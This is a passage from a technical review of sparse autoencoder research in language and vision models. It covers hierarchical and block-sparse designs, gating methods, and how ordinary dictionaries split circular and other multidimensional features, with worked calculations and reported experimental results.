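This is not enough to make the top-level latent meaningful. Suppose the activation has a component of size 1 along "dog", and the top level contributes t of it while the expert contributes u. The reconstruction is perfect whenever t + u = 1, so t = 0.2 and u = 0.8 is as good as t = 1 and u = 0. In the first case, the top-level latent mostly serves to switch on the expert. Muchane and colleagues therefore added a second reconstruction error for the top level alone:

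‖x − x̂‖² + β‖x − x̂_top‖², with β = 0.1

In the example, the added term is 0.1 × 0.8² = 0.064 for t = 0.2 and zero for t = 1. Training now favours solutions where the top-level latent represents as much as it can and the expert represents the rest. The weight is small because the top level can't reconstruct everything alone.

They also penalised overlap between the encoder vector of one top-level latent and the decoder vector of another, to make latents easier to combine. They are unsure whether it did, but the penalty kept the share of latents that never fired in a million tokens well below 1%. Standard autoencoders often need a separate loss term for this. That term takes as much compute as the experts but much more memory in a simple implementation, so the hierarchical version trained slightly faster in practice.

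### Results on Gemma 2 2B

Muchane and colleagues trained on 1 billion residual stream vectors from layer 20 of Gemma, collected by running the model on the first 256 tokens of Wikipedia articles. About half the tokens were English, and the rest came from 128 other languages. They rescaled every vector to length 1 and went through the data four times. Their baseline was a TopK autoencoder that also kept 32 latents and reconstructed activations about as well as Google's public autoencoders for the same model.

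At every size tested, the hierarchical autoencoder had higher explained variance and a better CE score than a flat autoencoder with the same number of top-level latents. The paper describes the improvement as dramatic. With 64 sublatents per expert, the hierarchical autoencoder matched a larger flat one, apparently with about 32,000 latents, using a quarter of the compute.

The comparison favours the hierarchical design by allowing it twice as many active values. Each of its 32 open latents has its own value and a value for one sublatent, for a total of 64, while the flat dictionary had only 32. Letting the flat dictionary keep 64 latents would have improved its reconstructions and added almost no compute, since nearly all the compute goes to encoding. The results therefore show that experts add capacity with little extra compute, but they don't show that a hierarchy reconstructs better than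 a flat dictionary with the same number of active values.

The hierarchical autoencoder also showed less absorption than the flat one on a standard test that uses the first letters of words, and its absorption grew more slowly as the dictionary got larger. The design gives a reason to expect this. In a flat dictionary, the latent for "short" can also represent "starts with S", which saves one active latent. If "short" were a sublatent of "starts with S", the top-level latent would have to be open whenever "short" was active, so absorption would not save a latent. But a sublatent has only one parent, and "short" both starts with S and is a word for size, so the autoencoder must either put it under one of the two or learn it twice. Absorption between top-level latents also remains possible.

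Muchane and colleagues also tested whether latents depended on language. They translated 1,000 English passages into French, Spanish and German with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, then compared the eight strongest latents on the last token of each version. The English and French versions shared an average of 3.8 of the eight in the hierarchical autoencoder and 3.1 in the flat one. The French and Spanish versions shared an average of 5.1 in the hierarchical autoencoder and 4.4 in the flat one. The hierarchical autoencoder had the higher average for all six pairs of languages.

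Most of the examples shown are categories. A latent for marriage has sublatents for divorce, engagement and weddings, and it also fires on the Hindi word "Shaadi". A latent for question words has sublatents for "what", "where" and "who". On a token from the name of the Smurfs' creator, the hierarchical dictionary combined a latent for the sound "pay", its sublatent for the spelling "Pey", and a latent for comic books. The flat dictionary used latents for "Pe" words and words ending in "ey", and none of its 32 active latents represented comic books. These examples show that experts can represent related meanings, but none of them is a circular feature.

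### SMixAE

Francel introduced SMixAE in 2026 as a step towards finding manifolds (smooth shapes, such as circles or curved surfaces) in language models without supervision. SMixAE has experts but no top-level latents. Each expert encodes the activation into a short list of numbers, called its bottleneck, and decodes that list into a contribution to the reconstruction. The bottleneck's norm, or length as a vector, determines whether the expert is used. SMixAE therefore has a norm gate, like Dalili and Mahdavi's autoencoder, and needs no separate score.

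It compares these lengths across a whole batch of tokens instead of one token at a time. Suppose a batch has three tokens, three experts and room for six active experts in total:

| Token | Bottleneck lengths | Kept by ranking the batch | Kept by taking two per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 4, 3 | 5, 4, 3 | 5, 4 |
| B | 4, 2, 0.5 | 4, 2 | 4, 2 |
| C | 1, 0.8, 0.2 | 1 | 1, 0.8 |

Ranking the batch gives more experts to tokens with more to represent. However, a token's experts then depend partly on the other tokens in its batch, so analysing a single token requires a fixed cutoff instead.

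SMixAE also applies a ReLU, so its codes cannot be negative. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun report Francel's earlier observation that the design failed on an artificial task in which several manifolds are added together. They raised its average recovery score on such a task from about 0.71 to 0.85 by allowing negative values and changing the selection rule, and they write that removing the ReLU mattered in all the variants they built.

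### Norm gates and learned gates

A norm gate has the advantage of needing no training signal of its own. The reconstruction error trains the coordinates, and their length is the gate. Fel and colleagues also give a statistical argument for it. They assume that each block is present with probability p, that its point is then equally likely to lie anywhere in a ball of radius R, and that the activation contains random noise with variance σ². The most probable code is the one that minimises

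½‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of open blocks), with λ = σ² log(V(1 − p)/p),

where V is the volume of the ball. If the blocks are perpendicular to one another and have perpendicular columns of length 1, opening block k reduces the first term by ½‖z_k‖². It is worth opening exactly when ‖z_k‖ is greater than √(2λ). Under these assumptions, a threshold on the norm is the best possible gate.

But the threshold depends on how common the block is. With width 2, R = 1 and σ = 0.1, a block present on one token in 100 should open when its norm exceeds 0.34. A block present on one token in 10,000 should open only above 0.46, because a small reading is more likely to be noise when the block is rarer. Fel and colleagues use a single p for all blocks, which gives them all the same threshold. When the encoder and decoder are separate, training can partly adjust for this by rescaling a block's coordinates.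 A learned gate can set a different threshold for each block directly.

The more important difference is at points near the centre of a block. If a block has one axis running from cold to hot, with lukewarm at zero, a sentence about lukewarm water gives the block a norm near zero. A norm gate then treats it like a sentence that doesn't mention temperature. A separate gate can open for temperature while the coordinate stays near zero. The weekday circle doesn't have this problem because none of its points lie near the centre.

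A block's norm can combine whether a feature is present with how much of it there is. Fel and colleagues rendered 3D models under a simulated sun and found a block in the vision model DINOv3 whose norm followed the brightness of the scene. The norm is therefore a useful measure of brightness, but the block is also most likely to be closed when the scene is dark.

Muchane and colleagues give examples of the opposite behaviour from small hierarchical autoencoders they trained on Gemma's unembedding matrix, which holds one vector for each token the model can output. In one run, the word "Queen" activated a top-level latent for "king" at 0.53, while the selected sublatent was about −0.001. The gate was clearly open, but the position inside the expert was almost zero. For "Chicago", a top-level latent for US states opened, and its sublatent for Midwestern states was also strongly active.

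Their gate still depends on magnitude, because it opens the 32 latents with the largest values. An expert that would add useful detail stays closed if its top-level latent is weak. A norm-gated block could also imitate the hierarchical design by using one coordinate to represent presence. For example, a block of width 3 could hold the weekday circle and the intensity direction that Engels and colleagues found, and its norm would include the intensity.

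Learning a separate gate doesn't guarantee better results. The gated group autoencoders that Engels tried in 2024 did not improve on ordinary ones. Reconstruction error also penalizes a gate only slightly for missing a small contribution, since omitting one of length 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the squared error. The hierarchical autoencoder avoids this problem because opening its gate also adds the top-level direction.

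The gates also differ in parameter count and computation. A norm gate adds no parameters, but it must compute the coordinates of every block before it can rank them. For 16,384 blocks of width 4 in Gemma 2 2B, this takes about 151 million multiplications per token. A learned gate needs about 38 million for its scores and then computes coordinates only for the open blocks. The learned gate's advantage in computation grows with the block width.

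A third kind of gate assigns probabilities. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) describes a mixture of factor analysers (MFA) trained on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. In the paper's tests, MFA often steered model outputs better than sparse autoencoders did. It divides the space of activations into regions and represents an activation by the centre of a region and the local variation around that centre. Its weights over regions sum to one and are the probabilities that each region accounts for the activation. Fel and colleagues point out that MFA therefore assumes one region per activation, whereas open blocks add their contributions. A token that is both a weekday and the start of a sentence would need a region for that combination.

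### Choosing a corner or giving coordinates

The designs also make different assumptions about what happens inside an open block. The hierarchical autoencoder activates only one sublatent per expert, so each expert can only add a multiple of one of 16 or 64 fixed directions to its top-level contribution. These directions can't all be perpendicular in 4 or 8 dimensions, but they don't interfere because only one is active at a time. This suits a category with a list of members. A block with signed coordinates can reach every point in its subspace, which suits a quantity that varies continuously. SMixAE is also meant to capture continuous shapes, but its ReLU restricts the coordinates it can use.

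The weekday circle from the first section makes the differences concrete. Suppose the hierarchical expert has one sublatent for each day and its top-level latent supplies the centre of the circle. The other two designs have a block of width 2 with perpendicular columns and a norm gate that opens at 0.34. The table gives the length of the reconstruction error in the plane of the circle:

| Point | One sublatent, learned gate | Signed coordinates, norm gate | Non-negative coordinates, norm gate |
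|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wednesday | 0 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Friday | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Halfway between Monday and Tuesday | 0.43 | 0 | 0 |
| A tenth of the way from the centre to Monday | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The single sublatent fails only for activations that lie between days, which will rarely matter if Gupta and colleagues are right that the days form separate clusters. An expert with seven sublatents would also keep the days together under one gate, unlike an ordinary dictionary.

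As with ordinary latents, the code would not show the order of the days. A researcher could recover it by comparing the sublatents' decoder vectors, which is much easier for 16 vectors in 4 dimensions than for the 25,000 latents that Engels and colleagues clustered. Even with the order recovered, sublatents would be a poor substitute for coordinates for a continuous quantity such as brightness, because the expert would have to divide the range into steps.

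## 2025 to 2026: why ordinary dictionaries break a multidimensional feature apart

In Engels's 2024 experiments, a dictionary with twice as many latents had about twice as many directions on each synthetic ellipse. A latent that covers part of a circle can't represent anything else. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, asked how much of a dictionary could be used up this way.

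### A limited supply of latents

Their model treats training as a problem of dividing N latents among the features in the activations. It assumes that each latent responds to only one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces. Absorption and superposition violate both assumptions, as Michaud and colleagues acknowledge, but the assumptions turn the total loss into a simple sum:

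Σ p_i L_i(n_i), with Σ n_i = N

Here p_i is how often feature i occurs, n_i is the number of latents it gets, and L_i(n_i) is its remaining loss, including the sparsity penalty.

A feature that is a single direction with a fixed strength needs only one latent, which lowers the feature's loss from 1 to λ. Additional latents don't lower it further. If all features are like this, the best solution gives one latent to each of the N most common features, and a larger dictionary always represents more of them.

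When researchers trained ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty on points from a circle, the loss kept falling slowly as they added latents, up to dozens. If a circular feature is common enough, giving it a thirtieth latent may therefore lower the total loss more than giving a rare feature its first.

To work out the consequences, Michaud and colleagues adapted a calculation that Ari Brill published in 2024 about the scaling of neural networks. Suppose feature frequencies fall as i^−(1+α), where i is the feature's rank, and the loss on each feature falls as n^−β. At the best allocation, moving a latent from one feature to another gains nothing. This requires p_i n_i^−(1+β) to be the same for every feature, so n_i is proportional to p_i^(1/(1+β)). With β = 0.05, a feature that is ten times as common gets about nine times as many latents. There are two regimes:

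- If α is smaller than β, the number of features found grows in proportion to N.
- If β is smaller than α, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)).

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent in the second case is 0.7, so a dictionary 100 times larger finds only 25 times as many features.

A single manifold can take up most of a dictionary's latents. In one simulation, the most common feature was a manifold whose loss fell slowly as more latents were assigned to it, and every other feature was a single direction. A dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features, because nearly all the other latents went to the manifold.

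### Are real autoencoders in this regime?

Michaud and colleagues leave this question open because nobody knows the true α or β. To estimate α, they looked at how often latents fire in Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of autoencoders. Between the 100th and the 10,000th most active latent, frequency fell with a slope of −0.74 in one dictionary and −0.57 in a larger one. They took this to suggest an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But in their model the slope is −(1+α), so these slopes would make α negative and put the autoencoders in the harmless regime. Both estimates are uncertain because they rely on the frequencies of latents, which may not match features one to one.

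β depends on the shape of the manifold. On hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, where every point is equally far from the centre, the loss fell roughly as n^−0.05 and was still falling at 10,000 latents. When the researchers let that distance vary between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped falling at about 2d latents for a feature of d dimensions, probably one for each direction along each axis. They saw the same plateau with a JumpReLU autoencoder, in which each latent has its own threshold.

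They consider this the strongest argument that manifolds do not waste latents in practice, because real features vary in strength. For example, the weekday circle that Engels and colleagues found widened with intensity.

They don't explain why varying the distance stops the splitting, but the encoder's threshold may be the reason. On a circle of radius r, an ordinary latent fires when r cos θ > c, where θ is the angle from its preferred direction and c is its threshold. With c = 0.94, the latent fires within 20 degrees at radius 1, within 62 degrees at radius 2, and never at radius 0.5. A latent therefore can't respond to the same narrow arc at every radius.

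Michaud and colleagues also searched Gemma Scope dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B for latents with nearly parallel decoder directions. If thousands of latents covered one small manifold, many decoder columns would have a neighbour pointing almost the same way, but few did. Some dictionaries had between 10 and 100 latents with a neighbour at a cosine above 0.97, but in the one they examined closely, those neighbours never fired in 250 million tokens. This is evidence against very fine splitting, but it doesn't rule out coarser splitting. For example, seven latents pointing at seven weekdays evenly spaced around a circle would have nearest neighbours at a cosine of only 0.62.

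### Capture, shattering and dilution

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) defines an autoencoder as capturing a manifold if one fixed set of latents reproduces every point on the manifold to within a small error, and the set has no more latents than the subspace containing the manifold has dimensions. For a circle of weekdays that lies in a plane, the same two latents would have to represent all seven days.

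The alternative, which they call tiling, takes two forms. In shattering, each latent fires on its own stretch of the manifold with little overlap, as when each weekday has its own latent. In dilution, several latents fire at every point, and the set changes gradually from one point to the next. Covering the manifold this way takes many more latents than it has dimensions.

Bhalla and colleagues prove that a dictionary can capture a manifold in a k-dimensional subspace under strict conditions. The dictionary must contain k directions that span exactly that subspace, the reconstruction error must be small, and the cosine between any two directions in the dictionary must be below 1/(2k − 1). For a circle, k = 2 and the limit is 1/3, so every pair of directions must be at least 70.5 degrees apart, a condition that a dictionary with one latent per weekday does not meet.

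The proof also replaces the trained encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit, a procedure that picks directions one at a time by how well each fits what remains of the activation. This procedure can use negative values, which a ReLU does not allow. Without negative values, a circle around the origin needs at least three directions, and three evenly spaced directions have pairwise cosines of magnitude 1/2. The theorem therefore describes what a good dictionary could do with ideal codes, but leaves open whether training an ordinary autoencoder would produce such a dictionary.

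The researchers first tested what training produces on synthetic data. They placed 48 shapes, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips, in a 128-dimensional space and added four of them together for each data point. They trained TopK autoencoders with 512 latents that kept between 3 and 25 active. With few active latents, the shapes shattered. With an intermediate number, compact groups of latents spanned individual shapes, and with many, the shapes became diluted.

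The best number of active latents is less clear than the trend. The capture score peaked at about four, but the latents that fired together formed the cleanest groups at about 8 to 16. The higher range is easier to explain because four of these shapes together occupy about ten dimensions on average, which four latents can't span.

Bhalla and colleagues then collected activations from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B for each of nine quantities, including temperature, age, colour, weekdays and years, mostly using prompts in which only that quantity changed. They trained autoencoders of five ordinary designs and kept those that explained at least about 85% of the variance. For each manifold, they added latents in order of usefulness and measured how well the chosen set reproduced it.

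On average, reconstruction stopped improving only when the set of latents was much larger than the manifold's dimension. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that ordinary autoencoders dilute manifolds. Because the curve averages over manifolds and designs, some individual cases may be closer to capture or to shattering. The weekday plots look more like shattering, since different latents dominate around different days. For calendar years, some latents fired once every ten years and seemed to represent the last digit, while others carried information about the decade.

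Most of these researchers work at Goodfire, an interpretability company. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* reports that a latent labelled "Cold weather and its effects" fires at one end of the temperature manifold and a latent for extreme heat fires at the other. Both labels are accurate, but a researcher could not tell from either label that the two latents belong to one scale.

Dilution also makes it harder to work out which latents belong to the same manifold. Engels and colleagues had clustered latents by the similarity of their decoder directions. Bhalla and colleagues compared this measure with four others, using the three most relevant latents for each of colours, weekdays and temperature. Similarity of direction did not separate the three groups, but two measures based on which latents fire together did. One was the probability that one latent fires given that another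 does. The other used an Ising model, a statistical model from physics that estimates how strongly two latents affect each other's firing after accounting for the other latents.

A test with nine latents is small, but the result makes sense because the directions of latents don't always show which ones belong together. Two latents that span a plane may be perpendicular, and two that each cover part of a circle may sit on opposite sides of it. An Ising model can detect both pairs, because the first pair fires together and the second tends not to. Bhalla and colleagues used this method to group all the latents of one Llama dictionary. They recovered the colour and temperature manifolds and found a new one for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements.

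They regard this kind of regrouping as a workaround, and Goodfire is developing architectures designed to find manifolds directly. They also left open the question of why training ends in dilution even though a compact solution exists. Dalili and Mahdavi proposed two explanations, one based on geometry and the other on the L1 penalty.

### How many directions a feature needs

The geometric answer is a bound on the number of directions. Take a feature that fills a d-dimensional subspace, and consider its points at distance t from the origin. Suppose the autoencoder may use at most k of its directions for any one point, and the error must never exceed ε. If k is less than d, the number of directions N must be at least

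C (t/ε)^((d−k)/k),

where C depends on d and k but not on the error.

The proof compares areas. Any k directions span a subspace of at most k dimensions, and the points on the sphere within ε of that subspace form a thin band. Each band covers at most a constant times (ε/t)^(d−k) of the sphere. There are at most about kN^k ways to choose k or fewer of the N directions, so there are at most that many bands. Together the bands must cover the sphere, so N^k must be at least a constant times (t/ε)^(d−k). Taking the k-th root gives the bound on N.

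For a circle (d = 2), the number of directions needed can be calculated exactly. If only one direction may be active and the error may be at most 10% of the radius, a line through the centre can approximate points within arcsin(0.1) ≈ 5.74 degrees of either end. Each line therefore covers 11.5 degrees at each end, or 23 degrees in total, so 16 lines are needed to cover the circle. An ordinary latent covers only one end of its line, so 32 latents are needed. If two directions may be active and signs are allowed, two directions are enough to reproduce every point exactly.

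The same reasoning gives minimum numbers for an ordinary sphere in three dimensions, again with signed values:

| Feature | Directions active at once | Needed for 10% error | Needed for 1% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 1 | 16 | 158 |
| Circle | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Sphere | 1 | at least 200 | at least 20,000 |
| Sphere | 2 | at least 6 | at least 15 |
| Sphere | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Most of the growth in dictionary size occurs when only one direction may be active. For the sphere, allowing a second active direction reduces the minimum number of directions from 20,000 to 15 at 1% error. Once the number of active directions, k, reaches the feature's dimension, d, the bound no longer requires any splitting.

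This limits what the bound can explain. In most designs, Bhalla and colleagues let their Llama autoencoders use at least 64 latents per token, and a weekday circle needs only a few. Whether those few are available depends on which other features are present on the token.

Dalili and Mahdavi tested this dependence on synthetic data. Each input was the sum of four features from a set of 256, and each feature had between 1 and 16 dimensions. They trained TopK autoencoders with 4,096 latents on these inputs. With 64 latents active per input, or 16 per feature, the autoencoder used about 32 latents for a 16-dimensional feature, two per dimension. With 32 active, it used about 647 and explained only 47% of the feature's variance, down from 93%. It used about 8 latents for a four-dimensional feature in both cases. Splitting appeared where the budget of active latents was too small for the feature,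 as the bound predicts.

The bound also weakens when other features are present. Overlap between features can increase the permitted error by as much as μst, where μ is the largest cosine between directions in different features and s is the number of active features. With 20 active features and μ = 0.01, the permitted error rises from 10% to 30% of the radius, and the minimum number of lines for the circle drops from 16 to 6. In the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, even two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.04. With that much overlap, the bound requires only two directions, which are already needed to span the plane.

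### Why an L1 penalty rewards extra directions

The second answer applies even when the dictionary already contains a perfect basis. Suppose a feature fills a plane, and the dictionary has perpendicular directions v₁ and v₂ that span it. For a point h = x₁v₁ + x₂v₂, the best code minimises

½‖h − a₁v₁ − a₂v₂‖² + λ(|a₁| + |a₂|).

Dalili and Mahdavi allow negative values here, so two directions cover the plane. Because v₁ and v₂ are perpendicular, we can solve for each coordinate separately. If x₁ is greater than λ, ½(x₁ − a₁)² + λa₁ is smallest at a₁ = x₁ − λ. This is the shrinkage that Rajamanoharan and colleagues described. The shrinkage is λ here instead of λ/2 because the error is multiplied by ½.

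If both coordinates are greater than λ, each falls short by λ, and the part left unexplained is

r = λv₁ + λv₂.

Now add a third direction halfway between the first two, d = (v₁ + v₂)/√2. Its dot product with r is λ√2. Giving this direction a small value b reduces the error by about bλ√2 and adds bλ to the penalty, so it is worth using. Including the second-order term, the loss changes by

½b² − λ(√2 − 1)b,

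which is lowest at b = λ(√2 − 1), where the loss is about 0.086λ² lower than before. The basis could already reach every point in the plane, but the penalty keeps it from doing so and leaves a gap for the diagonal to fill.

The actual reduction in loss can be much larger, because this calculation leaves the first two values unchanged. With λ = 1 and a point at (3, 3), the basis gives the code (2, 2) and a loss of 1 + 4 = 5. The diagonal alone, with a value of 3.24, gives a loss of 0.5 + 3.24 = 3.74.

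Dalili and Mahdavi also consider a dictionary whose spare latents duplicate the basis vectors. A copy of v₁ has a dot product of exactly λ with r, so using it does not lower the loss. Rotating the copy even slightly towards the diagonal raises the dot product above λ and lowers the average loss. A basis plus spare copies is therefore not even a local minimum.

How far would this go? For a unit circle with non-negative latents, the average L1 cost of an exact reconstruction is easy to calculate. If neighbouring directions are 2φ apart, a point at an angle ψ from the midpoint between two neighbours needs values that add up to cos ψ/cos φ. Averaged over the circle, this is tan φ/φ:

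| Evenly spaced latents | Average L1 cost |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1.273 |
| 8 | 1.055 |
| 16 | 1.013 |
| 32 | 1.003 |

Adding latents always lowers the loss, but going from 4 to 8 lowers it by 17%, while going from 16 to 32 lowers it by only 1%. In a real dictionary, those last 16 latents could probably reduce the loss more by representing other features. Dalili and Mahdavi don't account for this competition between features because they analyze one feature on its own.

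It also assumes the best possible code for every point. A trained encoder has to compute its code in a single step, so a dictionary that's better in principle may not be better in training. Experiments by Michaud and colleagues suggest that this limit on the encoder matters. With ideal codes, extra directions should help at any mixture of strengths, but their L1 autoencoders settled at about two latents per dimension once the strength varied.

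The first version of Dalili and Mahdavi's paper made stronger claims than these proofs support. Its abstract said that the L1 objective's descent directions "drive any trained dictionary into exactly that exponential regime", in which only one direction is active at a time. The text argued that a feature would keep gaining directions until it had on the order of (t/λ)^(d−1) of them, but only sketched this step. It also gave ½λ²(√2 − 1)² as a bound on the average saving over all points, although the calculation covers only points whose coordinates both have the right signs and exceed λ. The revision multiplies the saving by the share of such points and presents the result as showing only that extra directions can lower the loss when a basis is available.

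Neither version proves a similar result for TopK, which has replaced the L1 penalty in many newer autoencoders. Without shrinkage, a basis with enough active latents leaves no reconstruction error for a diagonal latent to reduce.

TopK autoencoders can still split a feature unnecessarily. In another experiment, Dalili and Mahdavi trained dictionaries of 256 latents on a circle and a helix, with four latents active at a time. Four are enough for either shape, but individual latents still responded only to short stretches of the curve. The TopK loss doesn't penalize this, because many different sets of directions reconstruct a circle equally well. These dictionaries also had 256 latents for a single feature, whereas in the experiment with 256 features, two latents per dimension would have used roughly the whole dictionary, leaving few for splitting.

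### Redundancy in published dictionaries

Dalili and Mahdavi also measured the redundancy in two published autoencoders, one for GPT-2 and the Mistral 7B one that Engels and colleagues trained. They grouped similar decoder columns into clusters and kept those with more than three members. For each cluster, they divided the number of columns by the number of principal components needed to explain 80% of the variation among them. The median ratio was 1.67 in Mistral and 2.18 in GPT-2. The two values aren't directly comparable, because they used spectral clustering for GPT-2 and linked columns with a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 for Mistral.

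They take these ratios as a sign that several separately gated latents share one low-dimensional structure. But the redundancy is modest. Even a cluster of mutually perpendicular columns, which has no redundancy, would score between 1.25 and 1.5, because the measure stops at 80% of the variation. Sixteen directions spread evenly around a circle would score 8. The median cluster in both dictionaries is much closer to the perpendicular case, although the median is weak evidence about the few clusters that hold features such as weekdays and months.

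## June 2026: signed codes, orthonormal blocks and a test with known manifolds

In 2024, Engels's groups could not cover a circle because their values were never negative, and apart from a few circles he had no known answers to check real activations against. In June 2026, Fel and colleagues, most of them at Goodfire, addressed both problems by building three autoencoders with signed codes, which they call block-sparse featurizers, and testing them on artificial data made from known shapes. They then trained the autoencoders on vision model activations.

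### Three encoders

All three designs reconstruct an activation by summing D_k z_k over the open blocks. They differ in how they compute the coordinates z_k and how they close blocks.

| Design | Coordinates | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | W_k x + b_k, with a freely learned W_k | keeps the s largest block norms |
| Grassmannian | γ D_kᵀ x, with perpendicular unit columns in D_k | keeps the s largest block norms |
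| Group Lasso | W_k x + b_k, with a freely learned W_k | soft threshold on each block norm |

The vanilla design caps the sum of the squared entries of each D_k at 1, which is meant to keep block norms from drifting and distorting the gate's ranking.

The Grassmannian design is named after the space of all subspaces of a given dimension. It has no separate encoder, so it needs only about half the parameters. Because the columns of D_k are perpendicular and have length 1, D_kᵀ x gives the coordinates of the activation's projection onto the block's subspace, and the block norm is proportional to the length of that projection. A single learned number γ, shared by all blocks, corrects the overall scale. The columns slowly stop being perpendicular during training, so the researchers make them perpendicular again every 20 steps. In crowded dictionaries, another feature may overlap the block's subspace,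 and the projection then includes part of that feature. A free encoder can learn to tilt away from the other feature, but this design can't.

The Group Lasso design shrinks each block with the operation that Theodosis and colleagues had used:

z_k → max(1 − θ_k/‖z_k‖, 0) · z_k

Here θ_k is the block's learned threshold. With a threshold of 2, a block of norm 5 has every coordinate multiplied by 1 − 2/5 = 0.6, and a block with a norm below 2 closes. Training penalizes the sum of the block norms only while more blocks are open than the researchers want.

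### Why count blocks, and why allow negative coordinates

The argument for a norm gate rested on a simple prior in which each block is present with probability p, and its point is then equally likely to lie anywhere in a ball of volume V. A closed block contributes log(1 − p) to the log-probability of a code, and an open block contributes log p − log V wherever its point lies. Opening a block therefore always lowers the log-probability by log(V(1 − p)/p), so the prior probability of a code depends only on how many blocks are open. For blocks of width 2 with a ball of radius 1 and p = 0.01, each open block lowers the log-probability by about 5.7, and three lower it by about 17.2, whether their points are near the centre or at the edge.

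Other priors give other penalties. If short coordinate vectors are exponentially more likely than long ones, the penalty on an open block grows with its norm, as in the Group Lasso design.

A ReLU inside the block confines the point to a cone, which contradicts the assumption that it may lie anywhere in the ball. With perpendicular columns, the cone covers a quarter of the ball at width 2, an eighth at width 3 and 1/65,536 at width 16. No choice of r columns can cover the whole ball, because non-negative sums of r vectors never fill an r-dimensional subspace.

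One extra column would be enough, as with three columns spaced 120 degrees apart in a plane, but the code's norm would no longer measure how strongly the feature is present. A point at distance 1 along the first column has the code (1, 0, 0), with norm 1. A point at the same distance halfway between the first two columns has the code (1, 1, 0), with norm 1.41. A norm gate would favour the second point only because of its angle. Signed coordinates on perpendicular unit columns give both points the same norm.

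### Known shapes, added together

For the artificial data, Fel and colleagues made 128 factors in a 128-dimensional space. Half were straight lines, and the rest were circles, discs, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls and helices. They rescaled every factor to the same average size, placed each in a random subspace, and summed four randomly chosen factors to make each of 300,000 training points.

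The score measures whether one block holds one factor. For each factor, they found the block whose opening best predicted the factor's presence, reconstructed the factor's contribution from that block alone, and computed R², the share of the contribution's variance that the block reproduced. They scored the ordinary TopK autoencoder more leniently, letting it use as many of its best-fitting latents as the factor has dimensions. Fitting each point with the true subspaces gave a ceiling of 0.99.

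| Method | R² as designed | R² after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Three block designs | 0.93 to 0.97 | – |
| SMixAE | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| TopK autoencoder | 0.53 | – |
| Mixture of factor analysers | 0.38 | 0.88 |

The repair to SMixAE combined signed codes with a separate choice of blocks for each point, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from the signs.

The mixture fails for a more basic reason, which is that it assumes one component per point and so can reconstruct a sum only as a weighted average of the components' individual reconstructions. Suppose four perpendicular factors each contribute a vector of length 1. The best weighted average gives each a weight of 1/4, which leaves three quarters of every vector unexplained and recovers 44% of the squared length. Fel and colleagues found that the mixture's overall reconstruction levelled off near 0.47. To represent these sums,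 a mixture would need a component for every combination, and there are more than 10 million ways to choose four factors out of 128.

The subspaces the mixture had learned were still good. When the researchers chose the few that best fitted each point and solved for all their coordinates at once, recovery rose to 0.88. They call this a heuristic because it drops the assumption that made the method a mixture.

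These scores come from data that match the designs' assumptions, and the researchers report each method at its best setting. The data are also much easier than those on which Engels failed. His 1,600 ellipses needed 16 times as many dimensions as the space had, with 16 ellipses present at once on average. The 128 factors here need about 237 dimensions, less than twice the size of the space, with four present at once. So signed codes and a shared gate may not fully explain the better result.

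### Features that split across two blocks

An independent replication gave lower scores. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, trained the Grassmannian design on similar data, with 256 blocks of width 3 and four active at a time. Average recovery was 0.77, compared with 0.36 for a single latent of an ordinary autoencoder with as many parameters. Grouping the ordinary latents after training, according to how they fired, raised their score to as much as 0.65, which closed much of the gap. When some factors tended to occur together, though, the best grouped score fell to 0.59, while the block design stayed at 0.77.

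Most of the shortfall in recovery came from features that had split across two blocks. Which features split varied across ten training runs, and a single block captured each feature in at least one run, so none was impossible to learn. The two blocks usually held perpendicular parts of the same shape. Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 such pairs through training. Both blocks began to respond to the feature at about the same time and grew more alike for a while. Then they separated, each improving on the points where it fired, until neither was redundant. The researchers say they don't fully understand this, because two complementary blocks reconstruct best when both are open, and a tight limit on open blocks discourages opening both.

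Changing the number of blocks did not help. Opening more blocks made the results worse, and with eight open for four features, every feature split. This matters for real activations, where nobody knows how many features are present and the right number of open blocks must vary between tokens.

Their remedy, Tournament Top-K, makes overlapping blocks compete. For each point, the gate considers blocks in descending order of norm and skips any whose subspace overlaps too much with that of a block it has already selected. Blocks that share a feature can then no longer reconstruct it together, so each learns to reconstruct the whole feature, and their overlap grows. Once the overlap passes a second threshold, the block with more wins permanently excludes the other. On the data with correlated factors, this raised the share of well-recovered shapes from 0.77 to 0.90.

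Jerpelea and Ananthram also tried to mix blocks of width 1, 2 and 3 in one dictionary, since a line leaves two columns of a three-column block unused. Wider blocks have larger norms on average, so they ranked above the narrow blocks and came to represent the lines as well. Dividing each norm by the square root of the width favoured the narrow blocks too much, and two other gates also failed. The best assignment would have had a lower loss, but a feature that settled early into a block of the wrong width could not move to another without first raising the loss, much as Engels's shuffled latents could not return to their groups.

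They found splitting in real vision models too. They usually had to switch off several blocks to see an effect from removing one feature in Meta's DINOv3 or OpenAI's CLIP.

In *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)*, Chang and Krutsylo (2026) used labelled objects in photographs to push each object's information into one block. For each category held out from this guidance, they picked the best block, which detected 66.1% of the image crops containing the object at a false-positive rate of about 5%. A vanilla block autoencoder with the same object losses, but a different starting point and fixed loss weights, detected 59.2%.

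### Description length in DINOv3

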